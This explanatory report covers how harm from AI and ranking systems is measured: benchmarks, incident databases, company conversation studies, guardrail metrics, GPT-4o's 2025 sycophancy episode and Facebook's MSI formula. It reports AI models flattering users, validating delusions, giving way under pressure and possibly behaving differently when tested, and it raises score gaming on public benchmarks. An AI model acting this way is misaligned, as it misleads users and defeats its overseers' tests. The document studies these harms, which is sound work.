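Sometimes there is no single correct way to divide responsibility for harm. Suppose 100 people read a false report that a fire has turned away, then lose their phone signal before the official warning arrives, and all 100 stay home. If either problem alone would have kept them there, fixing only one would have saved nobody. If it took both, fixing either one would have saved everyone, so each problem is responsible for all 100. With a complete record of events, investigators could tell which case was true, but not what share of the blame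 belongs to the false report.

Harm is also hard to measure without a baseline from before generative AI. Authorities were already recording losses from online fraud, so researchers can look for a change, but earlier disinformation campaigns mostly appear in scattered case studies that are hard to add up. In six of the seven scenarios that Lai and colleagues discussed with other experts, researchers would also need to identify which content AI had produced, which current methods cannot do reliably.

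Harm is easier to measure in a controlled setting. A hospital can record when doctors use AI and compare patients' results with and without it. Even when studying harm to democracy, researchers can ask narrower questions, such as how many voters went to the wrong polling place because an AI system gave them false information.

### Data held by the companies being assessed

Often the data exist, but the company under study controls them. *It's the Algorithm*, a study of misinformation measures published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that platforms could release internal research on whether their warnings and other information reduce engagement with misinformation, but have not. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset that Meta shares with researchers but, as of 2024, had not updated since 2022.

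Cooperating with platforms gives researchers better data but raises questions about independence. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the chronological feed study and supplied 12 of its authors. The academics' control over the analysis was a safeguard, but it could not prevent Meta from changing the ranking during the experiment. Although researchers register their plans in advance, platforms have no public register of major changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues say that the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 emergency changes are still not public, and warn that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows that researchers are watching.

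Browser extensions let outsiders run some studies without a platform's permission, but a volunteer's browser can't show what millions of other people saw. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers some rights to platform data, could help if regulators enforce it properly. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms.

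### What more data would fix

More data reduce random error. In the earlier example with a 60 percent recovery rate, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points, and one with a million in each to within 0.1. But in both trials, the share of people harmed could still be anywhere from almost zero to about 40 percent.

| Obstacle | Would more data remove it? |
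|---|---|
| Rare harms | Yes, with enough people and a record of who was harmed |
| Data held by companies | Yes, if outsiders can use and check them |
| Slow effects | Only with years of data and a comparison group that did not use the system |
| Interference | Only if researchers assign whole groups, and not for effects that reach everyone |
| Selectively recorded outcomes | Only with data on people the system would have rejected |
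| Several causes | Partly, if the causes vary separately, but data can't divide blame for a joint effect |
| Missing counterfactual | No, though facts about people can narrow the range |
| Disputed constructs | No, because people have to decide what counts as harm |

Recording more of an AI system's behaviour has limits too. A system may have an internal model that predicts how much harm its decisions will cause people. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observers can't work out this expected harm from the system's behaviour alone, because different internal models can produce the same decisions.

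## The measuring instruments in use and what each misses

Besides impact assessments and field experiments, four instruments for measuring harm from AI are in regular use: measures from AI ethics research, benchmarks of how models behave towards users, incident records, and AI companies' analyses of their users' conversations.

### Measures from AI ethics research

Computer scientists have proposed hundreds of ways to measure how fair, private or easy to understand a system is. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani et al., 2025) screened 1,618 papers and extracted 791 measures from 257 of them. Nearly half of the measures concern fairness. The table sorts all 791 by the main harm each relates to.

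| Kind of harm | Measures | A typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | How often an attacker can guess someone's private data |
| Social system | 205 | How well users understand why a model gave its answer |
| Allocative | 198 | One group's loan approval rate divided by another's |
| Representational | 104 | How closely a model associates certain groups with stereotypes |
| Quality of service | 53 | The gap in precision between groups |

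Most of these measures are applied to a model or its outputs and produce a ratio, a gap or a rating. About 57 percent are applied to the model and 43 percent to its output, with some overlap. Only a quarter involve observing people as they use the output. None of the 104 measures of representational harm do, although such harm includes the experience of being demeaned.

All 205 measures of social system harm concern either a lack of information, such as explanations that users can't follow, or environmental damage, such as the carbon emissions from training a model. None concerns cultural, economic or political harm.

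Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Most of the measures therefore indicate hazards. One of them, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's completed sentences that contain offensive language. If one company used a model with a score of 5 percent to help children with homework and another used it to write database queries, the children would be much more likely to read something hurtful, even though the score is the same. A researcher with a copy of the model can calculate the score in an afternoon. The harm happens later and elsewhere, so estimating it would require finding out who reads the output, how often, and how it affects them.

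Only 27 percent of the measures came with an explicit criterion, so many of them can't identify a hazard. One numerical criterion is an American rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the most advantaged group's. Other criteria are vague, such as the rule that good explanations should be "sparse". Only a few papers, all on energy and emissions, explained how to use a measure for long-term monitoring, so harm that builds up over years would go unnoticed.

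About a sixth of the measures rely on people's reports of their own perceptions, which bring researchers closer to what users experience. But people can trust a system that treats them badly or distrust one that works well.

The review's main search covered computing papers published up to August 2023, so it predates most research on chatbots. The counts also depend on how each paper described its purpose. For example, the same gap in error rates can count as allocative harm in one paper and quality-of-service harm in another.

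### Benchmarks of behaviour towards users

Some newer benchmarks test whole conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 809 metrics from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Each metric describes one behaviour, which is desirable in 460 cases, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and undesirable in 349, such as calling users by pet names.

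For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user in a conversation of up to six turns, with private instructions to push the tested model into failing. A third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the transcript and judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Each tested model had six conversations per metric, for a total of 48,540.

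The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 percent of the relevant conversations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1 percent. They avoided undesirable behaviour in 72.8 percent of conversations about privacy and security, but in only 16.3 percent of those about learning. In one conversation about learning, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay.

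These percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make them fail. When the project's own experts reviewed 86 conversations, they judged the pressure from these users significant or extreme in 71 percent. The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

The conversations involve no real person who could be harmed, so passing a metric on supporting users' independence doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent. Six turns are also too few to show whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over several months. It is also debatable whether some of the behaviours are failures. In one conversation, a user who was tired of conditional advice demanded a definite answer about a job offer, and GPT-5.6 Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." The benchmark counts this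 as a failure, but some people would want that kind of answer from an adviser.

### How far to trust the benchmark's scores

The automated judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the 19 outside experts covered only 18 of the 809 metrics, and only four of those 18 had several reviewers for each conversation. On these four, pairs of experts agreed between 44 and 73 percent of the time. Agreement was lowest on whether a model had helped someone learn step by step, so part of the difficulty is that the quality being measured is itself hard to judge.

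If the judge got one conversation in six wrong, whatever the correct answer, the benchmark would understate the differences between models. A model that avoids harm 80 percent of the time would score 70 percent, and one that avoids it 20 percent of the time would score 30 percent. If the judge instead made most of its mistakes by seeing harm where there was none, every model would look worse than it is.

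The models used as the judge and the simulated user were also among the ten tested. GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, and its scores placed it second on both kinds of metric, behind another OpenAI model. The ranking may be correct, but it would be more convincing if the judge were not one of the models tested.

Rankings also depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. By default, every conversation counts equally, so benchmarks with many metrics dominate. Two of the 26 benchmarks supply just over half of the metrics for undesirable behaviour. The table shows where the top four models on these metrics rank when every benchmark counts equally instead.

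| Model | Harm avoided, conversations weighted equally | Rank | Harm avoided, benchmarks weighted equally | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 1 | 63.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 2 | 58.5% | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 3 | 58.6% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 4 | 59.3% | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranks first and DeepSeek V4 Flash last under both methods, so the benchmark can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between second and fourth place. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend reading the results for each benchmark and metric instead of relying on the total.

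ImpactBench also can't measure harm to people outside the conversation. Its "social" metrics concern how one user relates to other people and institutions. If chatbots wrote most students' essays, universities might stop setting them, which would affect students who had never used a chatbot. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues would like future submissions to cover democratic participation and political information.

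### Records of incidents

Incident records cover harms and near misses that somebody has noticed. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, and groups reports about the same event under one incident number. By September 2026, these incident numbers had almost reached 1,700. Recent entries include an AI note-taker that wrongly recorded an Australian patient as using psychedelic mushrooms, and police officers who used a licence-plate tracking system to follow women they knew.

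The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds its cases automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out the events that involve harm or potential harm from AI.

A third project, at MIT, uses a language model to grade the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that the model rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. A "negligible" rating can mean that no harm of that kind was reported.

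Grading severity is hard even for people. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, which counts as only "fair" on the usual scale. Several language models agreed at least that closely with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion. That is useful for sorting a large number of reports, but the level of agreement between two people who often disagree is a low standard. MIT plans a larger study.

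A more basic problem, which better grading would not solve, is that incident counts depend on how much people use AI and how much of the harm gets reported. The table shows an invented example.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reaches the database | 1% | 4% |
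| Incidents in the database | 10 | 60 |

The number of incidents in the database rose sixfold, although harm rose by only 50% and the risk per use halved. A researcher could not work out any of the other rows from the last row alone.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes treating incident records as a lower bound on harm and combining them with other public data, expert judgment and an estimate of how much people use the system (exposure). The framework would classify the trend in the example as "mitigating" because harm per use is falling, even though total harm is growing. Both measures matter, since a developer might care most about harm per use, while a hospital treating the injured would care about the total.

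To correct for the growth of AI, the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* compares incidents with all AI-related events in the news. It finds that the number of reported incidents is rising but their share of these events is stable. This share corrects for the media's growing interest in AI, but it isn't a rate of harm, because news events are a poor proxy for how often people use AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall because journalists have lost interest in it, even if the harm continues.

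Voluntary reporting also skews the sample toward harms that are dramatic, easy to explain and easy to blame on AI. Reports can arrive years late. In September 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added a 2022 news story about a police lieutenant in Kansas, so its count for 2022 was still growing four years later. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable.

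According to TIME, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious incidents.

Diffuse harm is harder still to record, because it may involve no single event that a journalist could report. MIT says its severity scale doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Its *AI Incident Tracker* rates only one incident as causing more than negligible direct environmental damage, because electricity use spread across thousands of data centres doesn't look like an incident. Even when researchers uncover a diffuse harm, a database may list it as one case. An entry for the hospital algorithm that used costs as a proxy for need would count the same as an entry for the false note in the Australian patient's record.

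Incident records are better suited to showing what can go wrong and how organisations respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) acknowledges that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics and instead compares similar incidents that did and didn't draw a response from the companies involved. A development team can similarly search the records for what has happened with systems like its own.

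### What companies publish about real conversations

AI companies can observe far more than the press reports, because they hold their users' conversations. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many people show signs of distress or of heavy emotional reliance when they use ChatGPT. The last column of the table applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users, which is roughly how many ChatGPT had according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

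| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The share of users also differs from the share of messages by a factor of three to seven, so a company could make the same problem look larger or smaller by choosing which to count.

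Because the signs are rare, even a low rate of false positives could make most of the flags wrong. A share of 0.15 percent means the system flags 1,500 people in every million. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the people who showed no such signs, about 1,000 of those 1,500 flags would be mistakes. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates.

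The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. People may turn to it because they are already in crisis, and it may help some of them and harm others. To find out, researchers would need to follow these users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

OpenAI also reports that an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the rate of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent in these kinds of conversation. It doesn't give the earlier rate, so readers can't tell how many people still get a bad response. A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 20 percent to 7 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. On difficult tests, the updated model met the standards in 91 to 97 percent of cases, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that error rates on such tests don't represent average use. The standards are also open to dispute,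 since the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, looked for a less visible harm. They call people *disempowered* if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations.

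About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In such a conversation, Claude might confirm a user's belief that government agents were following them. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

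Potential for disempowerment is a hazard, but the researchers also found signs of harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, they had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it had written, and often regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not go back and tell the chatbot.

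The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would meet that standard. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not track users across conversations, and its results may not apply to other chatbots.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, especially from around June. Growth in personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

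User satisfaction is a poor measure of this kind of harm. In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values. A company that used thumbs-up ratings as its main objective could therefore reward its model for misleading people.

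The two companies' figures can't be compared directly because OpenAI counted users and messages, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and the two studies looked for different things. Each company also chose what to look for and what to publish about its own product.

### Which instrument suits which harm

The table shows what each instrument can register for the five kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Ethics measures | Behaviour benchmarks | Incident records | Companies' usage data |
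|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Gaps in approvals or errors between groups | Biased advice, for example about salaries | Refusals that become news | Little, since most such decisions happen outside the chat |
| Representational | Stereotypes in a model or its output | Biased replies to simulated users | Offensive outputs that become news | Demeaning replies, if the company looks for them |
| Quality of service | Gaps in performance between groups | Differences between teenage and adult scenarios | Conspicuous failures | Gaps between groups, if the company knows who belongs to each |
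| Interpersonal | Privacy risks and users' trust | Flattery and encouragement of dependence | Stalking, fake sexual images and similar cases | Signs of attachment, distress and regret |
| Social system | Energy use and how well users understand a system | Little beyond individual conversations | Sudden events, but not slow change | Trends among users, but not effects on everyone else |

The four instruments measure societal harm least well. A team worried about trust in public services, for example, would get little help from any of them. The team would need to survey the public repeatedly, including people who don't use the system, and compare places that introduced the system at different times.

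### Proposals for independent measurement

Several groups are trying to make measurement less dependent on companies and the press. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page sets out shared definitions and a common reporting framework so that countries can combine their records. This would make incident counts easier to compare, but interpreting them would still require a measure of exposure. Governments could provide one by requiring companies to publish how many people use each system and for what, figures that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* has to estimate.

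Others want outsiders to choose what benchmarks test. In October 2025, 80 experts from more than 40 institutions met to draft tests of how AI affects people, according to MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*. ImpactBench accepts metrics from clinicians, teachers and others who lack the technical skills to build a benchmark. It also summarises each model's results in an "AI nutrition label" for the public. GPT-5.6 Luna's label gives it a B− overall but an F for promoting learning, so a parent choosing a homework helper would need to look beyond the overall grade.

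Usage data are harder to share because conversations are private. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions for classifying conversations, which would let other companies produce comparable figures. An independent auditor could run the same instructions inside several companies and publish the results with their error rates. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also want simulations combined with evidence from real users. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their chat histories and answer questions about their health, relationships and work for a year or more. Volunteers are not typical users, but such a study could show whether people whose chatbots fail a benchmark's tests are worse off later.

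Independent benchmarks can also become less reliable when their scenarios are public. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their metrics and scenarios so that anyone can check them, and suggest that developers use the failures to improve their models. But a developer that trains a model on the published scenarios may raise the model's score without changing how it responds to real users. The organisers could reduce this risk by publishing the metrics but keeping some scenarios secret until they had used them.

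## Changing the objective after release

A company that finds harm in its usage data still has to change the system, and by then it may have strong reasons not to. The harmful feature may also have brought in users, and the evidence of its success is usually stronger than the evidence of its harm. Teams that run online services therefore try to settle part of the decision before launch.

### Deciding in advance when to turn back

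Suppose a video site wants to rank videos by how many comments it expects them to get. The team first chooses a success measure, such as the number of people who come back each day. It also chooses *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse while the success measure improves. These could be the number of harmful videos people see and the share of surveyed users who call their feed worth their time. Before releasing the new ranking, the team writes down what result would make it withdraw the ranking and names a person who can order the withdrawal. It then gives the new ranking to a small random group and enlarges the group in stages, while keeping some users on the old ranking for months.

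| Step | What it can detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on saved examples | Faults that somebody has already written a test for | Before release |
| Trial with 1 percent of users | Common changes in behaviour that the site records | Days or weeks |
| Release in stages | Severe faults at first, and rarer ones as numbers grow | Hours to weeks |
| Group left on the old ranking | Harms that build up, and gains that fade as the novelty wears off | Months |
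| Complaints, interviews and surveys | Harms that nobody thought to record | Hours for complaints, weeks for a survey |

A common mistake is to pass a guardrail because the trial found "no significant worsening". Suppose a team can tolerate a 2 percent rise in views of harmful videos, and the trial finds a 1 percent rise with a margin of error of 3 points. That rise isn't statistically significant, but the true figure could be anywhere from a 2 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. Under the stricter test from the Swedish breast-screening trial, the guardrail would pass only if the top of that range were below 2 percent.

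The stricter test needs more users, especially when there are several guardrails. If each of five independent guardrails has an 80 percent chance of passing a harmless change, the change will pass all five only a third of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about 1.7 times as many people. Rare harms require even larger trials. A trial would need about 290,000 people in each group to detect a rise of one-fifth from OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of possible suicidal planning.

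The more often a team checks a guardrail during a trial, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If each check has a 5 percent chance of one, ten checks have about a 19 percent chance of at least one. Sequential tests use a stricter limit at each check to keep the overall chance at 5 percent, so the team can watch continuously and stop a bad release early. Microsoft's engineers also check the experiment itself, according to The Morning Paper's *A dirty dozen* (2017). If they assign equal numbers of users to two versions but the records contain clearly more of one group, some data have gone missing and the other results can't be trusted yet.

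Comparing users left on the old version with everyone else shows what a company would lose by turning a feature off. In a 2018 presentation published by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee wrote that people use the site less as soon as they lose the ranked feed. But users on the old version still see posts written for the new ranking, so the comparison misses part of the new ranking's effect.

### How a target stops being a good measure

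According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 2018 column for the Columbia Data Science Institute, Chris Wiggins warns that a measure that serves a company's principles at first may soon work against them.

For example, Facebook began giving comments and reshares more weight in 2018. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the party's posts then went from half negative to 80 percent negative, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). The table applies those shares to ten posts a week, with invented comment counts.

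| | Half negative | 80 percent negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 5 | 2 |
| Negative posts | 5 | 8 |
| Comments (20 per positive post, 60 per negative post) | 400 | 520 |
| Comments from people who valued the exchange (15 and 10) | 125 | 110 |

As long as the mix of posts stays the same, the number of comments is a fair measure of good conversation. If the party's audience doubles, total comments and valued comments both double. But rewarding comments changes the mix, so total comments rise by 30 percent while valued ones fall by 12 percent.

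People who want an audience also adapt to new weights, such as those X published in 2026, so changing the weights doesn't end this process. A team can protect itself by keeping at least one measure out of the score, such as a survey that it uses only for checking. In January 2026, Meta described a ranking model for Facebook's short videos that learns from survey answers about how well a video matches the viewer's interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Those answers are probably closer to what people want than watch time is, but Meta now needs another measure to check the ranking.

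### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong when the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

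OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can reward an answer simply for agreeing with them. Sharma and colleagues later found a similar pattern in ratings of Claude.

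The warning signs before release were weak or came from people's impressions rather than measurements. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use saved conversations. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, a randomised comparison with the old version, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company weighed their impressions against the test results and chose to release the update.

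Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the *New York Times* reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had called the new version too sycophantic, and that the version had won its A/B tests because people came back more often. If the newspaper is right, the testers identified the fault and managers overruled them. In that case, a sycophancy test would have helped only if managers had agreed to abide by its result.

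The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so most of them could receive the update before the company had learned much from the first few users. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

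The Decoder reports that that version had problems with sycophancy too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) says that in March, a month before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them uniquely well. The *Times* investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. We can't tell from that number how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but the emails gave OpenAI a reason to investigate before April.

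Afterwards, OpenAI changed its release rules so that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is from proxy measurements or testers' judgment and the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to run early trials of some releases with volunteers. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests.

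OpenAI also made reducing sycophancy part of the training objective for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring the model's responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on saved conversations of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In a preliminary measurement on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. The second result is more convincing because it covers what people actually asked. But if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the method detects.

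### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that contact with other people was better for well-being than passive viewing, and expected people to spend less time on the site. The internal documents also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually leave.

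Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook's data scientists had just over a month to turn the goal into a formula. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and studied which kinds led people to post more. The result was a points system known as MSI.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
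| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that the event reply earned 30 points. A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The formula ignored the content of comments, so a stranger's insult of five different words earned 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like. The survey had also found that many people didn't much care whether their posts were reshared, yet a plain reshare was worth five likes.

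Facebook tested three strengths of the formula on some of its users before launch. An internal note from 2019 called the change "beneficial for most metrics", including daily users and revenue. But in surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it depended on Facebook for readers, but Facebook's own analysis that November found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Company researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and in April 2019 they passed on complaints from political parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India.

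This is good evidence about which posts the ranking rewarded, but weaker evidence about how those posts affected politics. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have reason to blame someone else for their negative campaigning. The 2020 election experiment that hid reshared posts detected no effect on political attitudes, but hiding those posts could not undo changes in what parties posted.

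The researchers focused on one prediction, called downstream MSI. It raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, giving it less influence on civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other topics. She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though the change was meant to correct a fault in MSI.

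Removing the prediction for only some topics also left gaps. Facebook's undated internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* explains that the classifier for civic posts had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. Staff planned a month-long experiment, mostly in such countries, that would include removing the prediction for all posts. Three percent of users would get one of three possible repairs, and 1 percent would serve as the comparison group.

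*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had also set no upper limit on a post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as high as a billion, so halving the score of a harmful post could still leave it at the top of the feed. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed cutting the reaction's weight that year, but the company did not reduce it to zero until September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not measurably fall.

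Facebook rejected the *Journal*'s account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied that the company ignores inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes have worse trade-offs than the problems they address. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that political divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Facebook (2021) had also told the US Senate that it would not consider a change successful if it increased both engagement and problematic content.

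Clegg's general point is fair, since no company can adopt every idea its researchers have. The researchers' claim was about the posts the ranking rewarded, and Stone answered a broader one. The assurance to the Senate is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's condition a year earlier, which required evidence that a change to reduce harm would not lower engagement much. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

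### Why one correction took days and the other took years

OpenAI's expert testers and Facebook's surveyed users both noticed a decline while the companies' success measures looked good. The public then noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, because anyone could see it by asking ChatGPT a question. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could undo the update without first working out which change had caused the problem.

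Facebook's users could see angry posts but not the ranking weights that promoted them. Connecting the two took internal researchers, who combined surveys, data on reshares and interviews with political parties in several countries. Publishers would not have dropped their new habits immediately if Facebook had restored the 2017 formula. Even a comparison with a group of users left on the old ranking would have shown only part of the harm.

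OpenAI was sometimes slow too. Its leaders received the strange emails in March, but it did not release GPT-5, which it trained to be less sycophantic, until August. Both companies also had commercial reasons to hesitate. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success, and in *Internal Fractures*, Christin, Bernstein and colleagues find that engagement dominates Meta's internal negotiations.

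A reversal rule would probably have helped Facebook more than OpenAI. If Facebook had committed in January 2018 to withdraw the formula when users rated their feeds worse, the summer surveys could have triggered a reversal almost two years before the company removed downstream MSI from civic and health posts. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to base such a rule on. It would have needed to let testers' objections alone delay a release, which is close to the policy it adopted afterwards.

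Somebody also has to be able to enforce the rule. At Facebook, the decision on the wider repair went to Zuckerberg, who had set the goal that the repair might have made harder to meet. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice.
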